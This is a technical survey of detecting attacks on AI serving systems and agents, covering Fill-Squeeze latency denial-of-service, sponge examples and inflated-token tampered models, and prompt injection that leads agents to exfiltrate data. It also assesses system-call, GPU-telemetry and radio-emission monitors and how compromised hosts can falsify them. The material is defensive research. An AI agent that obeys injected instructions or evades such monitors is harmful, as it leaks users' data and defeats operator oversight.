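One slow request doesn't necessarily delay others, because modern serving software uses continuous batching, which admits a waiting request as soon as any running one finishes. *Fill-Squeeze Scheduler DoS*, an entry in the software vendor Promptfoo's vulnerability catalogue, describes an attack that gets around this protection. It summarises experiments by Wang, Fan and colleagues in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026).

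The team first confirmed that continuous batching limits how much attack requests slow other users. Even when 50–75% of requests came from an existing attack that makes a model repeat itself, other users waited almost no longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

But this protection depends on free memory. In the "fill" stage, the attacker sends prompts that produce long answers until the key-value cache is nearly full. The next request in the queue then has to wait for memory, and under a first-come, first-served rule, even short requests behind it must wait. In the "squeeze" stage, the attacker sends small requests that push the cache over its limit. The server has to evict a running request and later restore or recompute its cached data. The attacker can tell when the cache is nearly full by timing the gaps between tokens, which grow as the cache fills.

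The table gives other users' average wait for the first token, in seconds, on a server running vLLM. ExtendAttack is an existing attack that lengthens reasoning.

| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack alone | Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

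These waits are roughly 70 to 800 times the normal ones. Promptfoo gives a range of 20 to 280 times, which also appears in the paper's introduction but doesn't match its main table. The results weaken the paper's claim that older attacks are largely ineffective, since ExtendAttack alone caused waits of over 10 seconds on two of the models.

The victims experienced the long waits, so an alarm based on total response time would flag ordinary users whose requests were stuck in the queue. A detector should instead measure the resources each request uses, such as GPU time, tokens, or cache memory multiplied by how long the request holds it.

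### Budgets and input length

As a simple defence, Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring the time or energy that ordinary inputs need, setting a cut-off, and stopping any request that exceeds it. The cut-off limits the damage even if the attacker knows about it. If the ReasoningBomb simulation capped each request at five times the normal average, the malicious requests, which make up 10% of the total, would take at most 36% of computing time.

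However, a single cut-off doesn't show why a request took so much GPU time. Suppose a server needs 0.2 milliseconds of GPU time to read each input token and 2 milliseconds to generate each output token, after dividing each batch's time among its requests. A user's request to summarize a long contract could exceed the cut-off because of its input, while an attacker's short prompt could exceed it by causing long reasoning.

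| | Long contract | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 80,000 | 200 |
| Output tokens, including reasoning | 2,000 | 9,980 |
| GPU time for input | 16 s | 0.04 s |
| GPU time for output | 4 s | 19.96 s |
| Total GPU time | 20 s | 20 s |
| GPU time per input token | 0.25 ms | 100 ms |

A 15-second limit stops both requests and a 25-second limit lets both finish, but their running times per unit of input length differ by a factor of 400.

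However, this ratio makes every short question look suspicious. If a student asks for a proof in 30 tokens and the model needs 5,000 tokens to find one, the GPU time per input token is 333 milliseconds, more than three times the attacker's. A better method compares each request with normal requests of similar length:

$$z=\frac{\ln L_{\text{out}}-\mu(L_{\text{in}})}{\sigma}$$

L_in and L_out are the input and output token counts, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln L_out for normal requests with the same input length. Suppose normal requests typically produce 1,000 output tokens for a 200-token prompt and 1,500 for an 80,000-token document, and one standard deviation is a factor of two in output length. The hostile prompt is then 3.3 standard deviations above the mean for its input length, and the contract is 0.4 above.

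The type of task matters as well as the length. In the o1 results, an attacked FreshQA request used 0.94 reasoning tokens per input token, almost the same as a normal SQuAD request. The total number of reasoning tokens separated the two groups much better, with averages of 160 and 570 for normal requests and more than 7,000 for attacked ones. Length normalization is most useful for total GPU time, because reading a long document takes up much of that time. But it can hide an attack on reasoning when the puzzle is inside a long document.

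Neither measure can separate an attack from an honest request for the same work. o1 may need about 20,000 reasoning tokens to solve a Sudoku for a user who asked for it. If an attacker hid the puzzle in a web page, stopping the request denies an answer to the victim of the attack. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's own question, which the web page can't alter.

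Defending against Fill and Squeeze requires limits per customer, because each of its small requests looks normal on its own. Promptfoo suggests tracking each user's ratio of output to input tokens. Wang, Fan and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread requests over several accounts, so they recommend limiting the cache memory each customer can hold across all accounts. Letting short requests overtake a blocked one would also remove most of the queueing delay.

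No published study appears to give a false-positive rate for a budget-based or counter-based detector of these attacks. If the cut-off were set at the 99.9th percentile of normal requests and the traffic didn't change, the detector would wrongly flag 0.1% of normal requests, or 1,000 a day on a service that gets a million such requests a day. It is unknown how many attacks this cut-off would catch.

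Other detectors examine the text or the model's internals. The detectors Liu and colleagues tested flagged 0.2% of ReasoningBomb prompts from the input alone and 1.6% when they also checked the output. *Breaking the Loop* (2025) trained a small classifier on activations to recognise when a model is stuck repeating itself. The classifier might not catch a model working steadily through a hidden puzzle. *PD³F* (2025) combines defences against several such attacks and reports that they reduce the damage.

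### Whether hardware counters add anything

For an ordinary language model, hardware counters probably add little. The serving software already records how many tokens it has processed and generated for each request, and how much of the cache each request holds. These counts are exact, add almost no overhead and belong to a single request, whereas a GPU timing covers a whole batch. Wang, Fan and colleagues found that the attention kernel slowed as the total amount of cached data grew, while kernels that mainly do arithmetic did not. A kernel trace could therefore reveal a full cache, but the software's own records already show this, along with which requests filled it.

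The same is true of early exits and candidate boxes, since the software can count layers and boxes directly.

Chips that skip zeros are the main exception, because the number of multiplications skipped can't be worked out from token or image counts. In the original sponge experiments, energy use rose by only 1–3%, but it also varied little between ordinary pictures. On ResNet-18, ordinary pictures used 51.7 millijoules on average, with a spread of 0.5, while sponge examples made with gradients used 53.4. If the spread is a standard deviation and the values follow a bell curve, the AUC would be above 0.99. However, sponge examples from the genetic algorithm averaged 51.8 millijoules, barely more than ordinary pictures. These figures come from a simulator without measurement noise, so a real chip would need a very precise energy counter to match them.

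A tampered model poses a different problem because every request takes more computation. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four models to write their answers in unusually small pieces, so that they generated 1.99 to 2.46 times as many tokens as the text needed. A detector whose baseline came from such a model would find no outliers. Hardware counters would record the extra steps but not their cause. The operator could instead run each answer through the tokenizer again and compare the resulting token count with the number the model generated. The two counts should be nearly equal for an untampered model.

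An outside measurement is more useful when the operator can't see or trust the software's own counts. The owner of a sealed device could measure the power it draws to find inputs that keep the processor busy for unusually long. On a server, a GPU that stays busy for much longer than the logged number of tokens should require may be doing work that is missing from the log.

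## Injected prompts and hijacked agents

An injected prompt doesn't necessarily slow a model down, because a hidden instruction to forward a file to a stranger may produce a short, quick answer. The prompt could still leave traces in the model's computation while the model reads the text. It could also leave traces on the host computer of an AI agent, a language model that can call tools such as a file reader, a web browser or a command line. Researchers have tested the effects on the host, but hardly anyone has looked for the effects on the computation.

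### Two prompts of equal length

No published study appears to have used hardware counters, kernel timings or scheduler traces to detect injected prompts or jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training). For dense models, there are good reasons to expect a weak signal.

The software that runs a model normally chooses kernels by the sizes of the arrays, not the numbers in them, so it launches the same kernels in the same order for a harmless input and an injected prompt of the same length. Suppose an assistant reads one of two 200-token emails. One ends with a request for the user to confirm a meeting, and the other ends with an instruction for the assistant to send out the user's passwords. If the model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a typical weight matrix in one layer holds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, and applying it to either email takes 200 × 4,096 × 4,096,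 or about 3.4 billion, multiplications. Attention relates each token to itself and to every earlier token, which gives 200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100 pairs for either email.

An attacker usually adds text to the prompt, making it longer. A 50-token instruction in a 2,000-token web page adds 2.5% to the page's length. Ordinary pages vary far more than that, so the increase is useless as a warning sign, but it could easily mislead an experiment. *PAGE404* (2026), a study of eavesdropping on GPUs, estimates the length of prompts and answers from inference time, which is linked to token count. A detector trained on pages with and without added instructions could score well just by measuring length. A fair test would need prompts of equal length, answers of equal length and the same amount of cached text.

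The argument is weaker for models that do different work for different tokens. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that equally long instructions could produce different GPU timings on a mixture-of-experts model that ran each expert separately. But with fused kernels, which combine the experts' work, all 360 generation steps they profiled launched the same sequence of 216 kernels. Some models use sparse attention, which consults only part of the earlier text, chosen according to its content. *SparLeak* (2026) reports that GPU signals from such models can reveal general properties of a prompt. Neither study tried to recognise attacks.

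The clearest differences between ordinary and malicious prompts are in the values the model computes. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) detected jailbreaks from a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. An operator who can read these numbers doesn't need a hardware trace. Power draw also depends on the values, but nobody appears to have tested whether a power measurement on a GPU can distinguish two prompts of equal length. Gao and colleagues showed that cache traces can reveal which words a prompt contains, but the operator already has the prompt.

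### Recognising the job but not the input

GPU telemetry can identify what type of job a GPU is running. In *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026), researchers recorded a single GPU's power draw while it trained and ran Llama and Qwen language models, and while it trained BERT, an older language model, and ResNet-50, an image classifier. They built a detector using only the recordings of Llama training. It placed Qwen training close to Llama training, and inference and ResNet-50 training further away. BERT training fell near the boundary.

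These jobs follow different patterns over time. Training repeats a cycle in which the model processes a batch, works backwards through its layers to compute gradients, and updates its weights. Inference needs only forward passes. Harmless and injected prompts both lead to inference, so a detector could separate training from inference perfectly and still be unable to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

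More detailed measurements can distinguish more kinds of work, but collecting them can greatly slow the workload. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), the WAVE system identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters per kernel, but added 1,200–5,300% overhead. At that rate, a request that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds.

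### System calls made by agents

If an agent follows an instruction to copy a password file to a stranger's server, some program on the host has to open the file and connect to the server. Programs do both through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. A record of these calls can include the file's path, the server's address and the program responsible, none of which appear in counter totals or context switches.

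An agent's own log may omit what happens inside a tool call. If an agent runs a build script, its log might show a single tool call even though the script opens dozens of files. *AgentTracer* (2026), which traces injected prompts through an agent's recorded activity, does not directly follow malicious code inside a tool call, but notes that records of system calls, files and network traffic can supply the missing detail. The monitor has to follow every program that the agent starts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) used eBPF to check whether attacks on agents had succeeded. Its monitor initially covered only one process and had to be extended to child processes and to commands for Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers.

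*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links system events to the messages between an agent and its language model. It links an event to a message if the event came from a program the agent started, happened shortly after the message, or used a file name, address or command from the message. Another language model then reads the linked record and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

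To test an injected prompt, the team asked an agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence. However, this was a single case study, and the paper gives no detection or false-positive rate. Monitoring slowed three programming tasks by 0.4–4.9%.

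King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the main quantitative evidence in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, each in a new container, with about 3,500 system events per session. They then trained or prompted ten detectors with system calls, application records (the user's prompt, the agent's transcript and its list of tools), or both. The table shows the average AUC for six of the 12 attack types, when the detectors' training data or examples covered the same type.

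| Attack | Application records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Running an injected command | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Reading stored credentials | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's description | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
| Misleading references in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

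The largest gap is for secret copying, because neither the read nor the write appears in the transcript. A misleading-reference attack affects only text and causes no distinctive system calls. An injected prompt that only changes an answer may therefore leave nothing useful in the system-call record, which supports treating the model's input and the agent's actions as separate detection problems.

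King and colleagues counted a session as an attack only if a rule detected the attack's effect in the records, which favours attacks that leave visible evidence. When they also counted sessions in which the agent used the poisoned material without a visible effect, AUCs changed by at most 0.045, so the labelling rule probably doesn't explain the results.

Detection was harder when the team left a whole family of attacks out of the training data. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.750 with system calls and 0.850 with both kinds of evidence. A small language model fine-tuned on summaries of system calls did best, with an AUC of 0.922. If its scores for normal and malicious sessions follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 37% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

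Ordinary agents also start programs, search files and contact servers. The median normal session closely resembled the median malicious one, and the differences appeared mainly in the most extreme tenth of sessions. This may be why the default rules of Falco, a widely used security monitor for servers, did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.572.

A detector can also learn patterns specific to one agent's software. When the team tested detectors on 592 sessions from a different agent, the AUC of one detector, TabPFN, fell to 0.662, mainly because it used a count of files in the temporary folder. The original agent always wrote files there, but the new one left the folder untouched in 57% of sessions. Three other detectors transferred better, with AUCs of 0.842 to 0.998.

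### ClawGuard's radio receivers

In *ClawGuard*, Gan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise an agent's "skills", tool calls that last several seconds, such as analysing a database or compressing log files, from outside its computer. They placed two software-defined radios (receivers that a computer can tune) about 2 centimetres from a laptop. They tuned the radios to frequencies where they expected to pick up processor and memory activity, respectively.

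The main data set has 12,232 recordings of 16 benign skills and 22 attack skills. ClawGuard cuts each recording into overlapping half-second windows so a short attack isn't lost in the average of a longer task. It describes each window with 320 numbers, such as the signal's strength at different frequencies, and corrects them for temperature. A classifier then labels each window as background, normal or attack, and the system combines these labels into a decision about the whole recording.

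ClawGuard achieved an AUC of 0.9945 on 11,800 recordings. At the chosen threshold, it caught all 1,650 attacks and flagged about 118 of the 10,150 normal recordings (1.16%). This is the strongest published result for detecting hijacked agents from a physical signal, but there are several reasons for caution.

One concern is how the team collected the data. The paper lists smaller data sets in which benign recordings last 8 seconds and attack recordings last 20. If the main set has the same structure, a detector could learn to recognise recording length or collection session. On the 16 benign skills, the measurements contained about 18 times as much information about the collection cycle as about the skill. The team held out whole cycles for testing, but this wouldn't remove differences in how the attack and benign recordings were collected if each cycle contained only one type.

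Results were also weaker on the smaller sets, where four versions of the window-based detector caught 83–86% of attacks. The paper doesn't explain why the main test reached 100%.

### The governor artifact

The team tuned one receiver in the original experiments to 1.8 GHz because they expected a signal from the processor's clock there. But laptops use software called a governor to change their clock speed with load, so a task that makes the processor busy can move the clock signal into or out of the receiver's range. The receiver then records a change even if the task has no distinctive electrical pattern. The original detector relied heavily on measurements around 1.8 GHz.

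This weakens the argument for an independent sensor. An attacker with full control of the computer can change the governor's settings, and an operator who fixes the clock speed might remove much of the signal by accident.

The team then searched from 1 to 3,000 MHz while the laptop was idle, busy with computation or busy with memory. They chose 80 MHz for the processor and 800 MHz for memory, and made new recordings over 98 minutes. On the 14 attack types that remained after filtering, ClawGuard classified 88.3% of recordings correctly. It caught 90.3% of attacks but also wrongly flagged 30% of background recordings.

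The share of attacks in this test can be worked out from these rates. If a fraction *a* of the recordings were attacks and the rest were background, then

$$0.903a+0.700(1-a)=0.883$$

so *a* is about 0.90. A detector that flagged every recording would therefore have scored about 90%, slightly more than ClawGuard. Averaging ClawGuard's accuracy on attacks and on background gives 80.2%, so the new frequencies do carry a signal. However, the new data set contained attack skills and idle time, with no benign skills. The result doesn't show whether ClawGuard can tell an attack from legitimate work at these frequencies.

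### From single skills to whole workflows

ClawGuard's full design depends on recognising a sequence of skills. Suppose a user asks an agent to open a file, summarise it, write an email and send it. The defender stores this plan on a separate machine, reconstructs the sequence of skills from the radio signal, and compares it with the plan. An extra step, such as copying a credential, would suggest that someone had hijacked the agent.

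The paper doesn't test this comparison at scale, and its recognition results suggest it would be difficult. The average F1 score was 0.894 with three carefully chosen skills, but fell to 0.146 with all 16 benign skills, compared with about 0.06 for random guessing. Only 12 of the 120 possible pairs of skills had an F1 score above 0.80. Even if ClawGuard recognised each skill correctly 90% of the time, it would get all four steps of a four-step plan right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The defender could ignore single mismatches to avoid false alarms, but would then miss an attack that adds one step.

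Detectors trained only on normal recordings didn't work either. Several performed close to chance, because benign skills differed greatly from one another and many attacks resembled them. ClawGuard therefore needs examples of attacks, and its headline result is weak evidence of how well it would detect attacks unlike those in its training data.

The experiments also relied on the host, because they used event records from the agent's software to find the part of each recording in which a skill was active. Gan and colleagues propose using a schedule from a trusted outside source instead, but that could be less precise, especially if an attacker delays or adds steps.

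### When the host is compromised

The main argument for an outside sensor is that an attacker who compromises the host can falsify its records. If an injected prompt leads an agent to run code that gains control of the kernel, the attacker can delete logs, disable an eBPF program or feed false counter readings to a detector on the same machine.

In their evaluation, King and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the monitor. Their tracing program ran inside the same container as the agent, with a permission that a malicious agent could in principle use to interfere with it. Such an attempt would appear in the trace, but the detectors did not use that information.

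GPU telemetry has a similar problem when the operator is the suspect. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) considers an inspector checking whether a data centre is secretly training a model. The operator could invent telemetry readings, or replay readings from an authorized job while a hidden one runs, so the study uses a current probe that belongs to the inspector.

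Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a similar idea with 23.4 hours of recordings from a coil that measures a GPU's supply current. A detector that learned only from idle time and declared inference flagged at least 99.9% of short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is good evidence that an outside sensor can recognise a forbidden type of job, but training differs from inference much more than one prompt differs from another.

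An outside sensor still needs trustworthy reference data. Kimpson warns that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the declared work can make the check unreliable, and ClawGuard needs an accurate copy of the agent's plan. The table compares the main kinds of record.

| Record | What it can reveal about an agent | Who could falsify or disrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and tool calls | Instructions, tools and their arguments | Anyone who controls the agent's software |
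| System calls | Programs, files and network addresses | Anyone who controls the kernel or the tracing program |
| CPU counters and scheduler events | Amount and timing of work | Anyone who controls the kernel |
| GPU telemetry | Type of job | Anyone who controls the host |
| Radio emissions or supply current | Rough type of activity | Anyone with access to the sensor, or software that disguises the activity |

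Many injected prompts never give the attacker control of the kernel, because the agent can do the damage with permissions it already has. In those cases, the host's system-call record is still reliable and contains far more detail than a radio signal. An operator can run the monitor outside the agent's container and copy each event to another machine immediately. An attacker who later takes over the host could stop new events from arriving but couldn't erase the copies, which might include the start of the attack. Outside sensors are most useful after such a takeover.

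Low-level records don't help much if an injected prompt changes only a detail of an authorized action. Suppose hidden text changes the recipient of a report an agent is about to email. The radio signal would be almost the same, and the system-call record might show only an encrypted connection to the usual mail server. The new address would appear in the agent's tool call, where the operator can compare it with what the user asked for.

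## Malware detection, false alarms and adaptive attackers

Researchers began using hardware counters to detect malware before they used them to detect adversarial examples, so other teams have had time to check the early malware results. Malware should also be easier to detect, because a malicious program runs its own instructions, while an adversarial image is processed by the same program as a clean one. If promising results for malware weakened under closer testing, results for adversarial examples need at least as much scrutiny.

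### An early success with malware

In 2013, *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters*, by Demme, Maycock and colleagues, proposed detecting malware from hardware counter readings instead of searching for known strings of code, as some antivirus software does. Malware writers can rewrite their code to evade such a search, but every version still has to do the same job, such as logging a phone's location, so the team expected different versions to produce similar readings. They collected readings from 503 malicious and 210 harmless programs on Android and Linux, trained classifiers on some versions of each malware family, and tested them on others.

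For some mobile malware, accuracy was nearly 90% with a false-positive rate of 3%, but results varied widely between families. With false positives limited to 10%, the detector flagged 96.6% of threads from a family called AnserverBot but only 25% from another, DogWars. AnserverBot supplied 83% of the malicious threads in that test, and the detection rate for the other 36 families combined was 77%. Most of the harmless test data also came from a single Android system program, netd, which the classifiers recognised very well. Removing it made the results worse.

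Demme and colleagues also looked for spy programs that monitor the cache. They caught every attack without a false alarm, but the test included only about 24 attack threads, all using variants of one standard technique. Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?*, later built a detector that matched published results for such attacks. When they hid an attack inside a modified harmless program, the counter values did not change by a statistically significant amount.

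### A different split and a thousand repeats

In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) re-examined malware detection with 962 malicious and 962 harmless Windows programs. They ran each program 32 times for a minute, then split the recordings into training and test sets in two ways. Splitting by recording assigned a random 90% of recordings to training, so nearly every program in the test set was also in the training set. Splitting by program kept all 32 recordings of a program in the same set, so the detector was tested only on programs absent from the training set.

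They also repeated the whole evaluation 1,000 times with different random splits. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for five of their six classifiers. The sixth did not score above 15% on any split.

| Classifier | One split by recording | One split by program | Average of repeats, by recording | Average of repeats, by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
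| Decision tree | 83.4 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.6 | 80.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| AdaBoost | 75.0 | 70.3 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| Neural network | 78.8 | 35.7 | 74.0 | 73.7 |

In the single splits, every classifier did worse on unseen programs, and the neural network collapsed. Over 1,000 repeats, the averages were almost the same. The main change was in the spread of the scores, which was 1.1 to 1.8 times as wide when the team split by program. The neural network's 35.7% is nearly eight standard deviations below its average, so it looks more like a failed training run than a typical result for unseen programs. (The paper's abstract attributes the lower set of scores to the repeats, but its results table gives them for one split.)

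The nearest-neighbours result may explain why the split mattered so little on average. This method labels a recording according to the five most similar ones in the training data. When the team split by recording, the training data included about 28 other recordings of the same program. If a program's recordings closely resembled one another, the method should have been almost perfect, but it scored 84%. The recordings probably varied so much from run to run that the models could memorise little about each program. Where recordings are more consistent, as in the brain-signal studies, a careless split can distort the results far more.

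Zhou and colleagues list Demme's study among those that split their data by recording. Demme and colleagues say they did this only for malware families with a single version, about half the families in their results.

Even the best average scores are too low for practical use. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a detector could wrongly flag 264 of the 1,323 executable files in a standard Windows 7 installation. That estimate uses the share of *alarms* that are false (20%) as if it were the share of *harmless files* that the detector flags. For the random forest on unseen programs, 84.4% of alarms were correct and the detector caught 78.4% of malware. With equal numbers of malicious and harmless programs, the false-positive rate is

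$$0.784\times\frac{1-0.844}{0.844}=0.145$$

or about 192 of the 1,323 files. The corrected figure is lower, but no one would install such a detector.

The team also added ransomware to Notepad++, a text editor, so that it encrypted one file every five seconds. Five of the six classifiers raised no correct alarms, because the editor's normal activity hid the encryption. Zhou and colleagues argue that the problem is fundamental, because a privacy tool and ransomware can run the same encryption code. They differ in who holds the key, which hardware counters don't measure. An injected prompt that changes only an email's recipient is hard to detect for the same reason.

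Some of this criticism may now be out of date. In *A Cautionary Tale* (2021), Zhou's team report that many later studies avoided the mistakes they had identified.

### Errors in the counts

*The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 41 security papers that relied on counters. Only four acknowledged that counts can vary between identical runs, and none tried to correct the resulting error. Researchers in fields such as performance analysis were much more wary, and more than 45% of the papers from those fields did not recommend using counters.

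Some errors were very large. One test program used a single repeated instruction to write a million values to memory, and the processor counted 253 instructions instead of about a million. Other errors came from page faults, which occur when a program accesses memory that the operating system has not yet set up for it. Each fault added one to the instruction count.

Context switches caused further errors. Several malware detectors checked which program was running only when they read the counters, so their counts could include events from other programs. Das and colleagues compared this method with one that also saved and restored the counts at every context switch. They kept the processor more than 60% busy, and one malware sample was switched out 11,735 times in a minute.

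More accurate counting raised the F1 score for separating malware from harmless programs only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.89. In telling 14 malware families and a web browser apart, a decision tree's average score rose from 0.75 to 0.82, and its score for one family rose from 0.62 to 0.94. Counting errors therefore did more harm when the programs were harder to tell apart. A clean photograph and an altered one processed by the same network are probably harder to tell apart than two malware families.

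More frequent readings can also make detection worse. In another experiment, Das and colleagues tested a published method for detecting attacks that string together fragments of a program's existing code. The method caught 19% of these attacks when the processor paused to report after every six suspicious events, and none when it paused after every suspicious event. Each pause added to the instruction count that the method relied on. A monitor that interrupts a neural network to take many samples could have the same problem.

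### Which checks the input-detection studies made

Research on malware detection suggests several checks for any detector of anomalous inputs. The table shows how some of the main studies handled them. Bouhlal and Brust's short summaries of AdvHunter and the study by Derasari and colleagues don't cover these checks.

| Check | What the studies did |
|---|---|
| New inputs in the test set | Bouhlal and Brust tested on separate recordings, but versions of one photograph could be in both training and test data. Zoppi and Ceccarelli's random split also separated readings taken moments apart. |
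| Attacks missing from the training data | EMShepherd and AdvScan learned only from normal inputs. SAMURAI's detector trained and tested on DeepFool alone. |
| Several machines | Paul and Zuzak used two microcontrollers but recorded new templates for each, so no template had to work on an unfamiliar chip. |
| Background load | Bouhlal and Brust's readings included other activity on the board, but the team could not separate its effect from that of the images. |
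| Software updates | Paul and Zuzak warn that updating the model could cause false alarms, but did not test how long a template stays valid. |
| Clean inputs that the model misclassifies | The AdvScan paper doesn't report whether its normal test inputs included any. |

King and colleagues found, with a different agent, that moving a detector to a new setting can have a large effect. Even a small change in normal readings can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose a detector flags any count more than 2.33 standard deviations above the normal average, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If a library update raises all counts by two standard deviations, the false-positive rate rises to 37%. If background load leaves the average unchanged but doubles the standard deviation, the rate rises to 12%. Recording normal inputs before and after an update, and with and without a second program running,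 would measure both effects without any attacks.

Detectors need a separate test on clean inputs that the model misclassifies. Many experiments use only correctly classified images as their normal examples, which makes sense for measuring whether an attack changes the label. But a deployed detector will also receive clean inputs that the model gets wrong, and it may flag them if it works by detecting mismatches.

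Suppose a model classifies 95% of clean images correctly, and a detector flags 1% of the correctly classified images and 90% of the misclassified ones. In 10,000 clean images, the detector raises 95 false alarms on correctly classified images and 450 on misclassified ones. An operator would see a false-positive rate of 5.45%, but a study that excludes misclassified images would report 1%.

The best control is to compare altered images with unaltered images that the network misclassified under the same label. If the AUC between the two groups is near 0.5, the detector responds to errors in general and can't separate attacks from ordinary mistakes. This is probably partly true of EMShepherd, since it rarely flagged altered images that the network still labelled correctly.

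### When attacks are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. If a share p of inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of normal inputs. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%.

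Catching the last attack would hardly change this percentage, but lowering the false-positive rate changes it a great deal.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

Even a test with no false alarms needs about 30,000 independent normal inputs to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, and 300,000 to show that it is below 0.001%. AdvScan produced no false alarms on what were probably about 6,400 normal inputs, but at this attack rate that result is still compatible with only 17% of its alarms being real. Adding more attacks to the test doesn't help measure the false-alarm rate, because only normal inputs can cause false alarms.

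Demme and colleagues suggested using counters as a first filter, followed by a slower, more thorough analysis of anything they flag. Suppose a second detector also catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of normal inputs, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It would leave 98 real alarms and 100 false ones per million inputs, so about half the alarms would be real. This is a sensible use for a hardware signal that takes little computation to collect. But if both detectors react to clean images that the model misclassifies, their mistakes aren't independent and the second stage will remove far fewer false alarms. The system will also miss any attack that the first detector misses, because the second never examines it.

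### When a detection claim implies too much

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, provides a way to judge whether a very strong detection claim is plausible. The paper treats a detector f as a classifier that can also reject an input, written ⊥. For a clean image x with correct label y, the detector is robust at distance ε if

$$f(x)=y\quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat x)\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every }\hat x\text{ within }\varepsilon\text{ of }x$$

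A detector succeeds on an image if it accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an input and, for at least the same share of images, gives the correct label under any change of up to ε/2.

Suppose an attacker alters a clean image x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier uses the detector's label, which must be correct. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it must also be correct.

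This search could take impossibly long, so the classifier is impractical, but constructing it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If so, a detection claim that implies a far better classifier than any known one deserves as much suspicion as a direct claim to have built that classifier. This last step is a judgement based on experience and not part of the proof.

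Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best available at the time. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes with a Euclidean distance of up to 2.9. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 75% at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Such claims arose mainly because most of the teams had tested only a few fixed attacks and then treated their detectors as robust against all attacks.

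The theorem doesn't cover every kind of anomalous input. Its step from ε/2 + ε/2 to ε requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and Tramèr points out that the usual measure for adversarial patches, such as stickers, doesn't. An injected prompt may have no clean original to measure a distance from. The theorem also concerns wrong labels, so it doesn't apply to a sponge example that only wastes time. An AUC alone can't be converted into a claim about robust accuracy.

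### Whether noisy hardware signals are an exception

The theorem can still apply to a detector that reads cache misses or power, even though the detector's decision depends on more than the image. The trace results from the image, the model and the state of the machine. Unless the machine's state reveals something about the attack, anyone could in principle obtain the same information about an image by running it on the same device.

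Tramèr notes that the result also extends to detectors with random behaviour. One way to remove the randomness is to run every candidate image many times under comparable conditions and reject it if the detector raises an alarm in more than half the runs. The construction then works as before. This majority vote can fail on an image only if the noisy detector fails at least half the time on that image or on some altered version of it. The share of images on which the vote fails is therefore at most twice the noisy detector's average failure rate against the best attack on each image.

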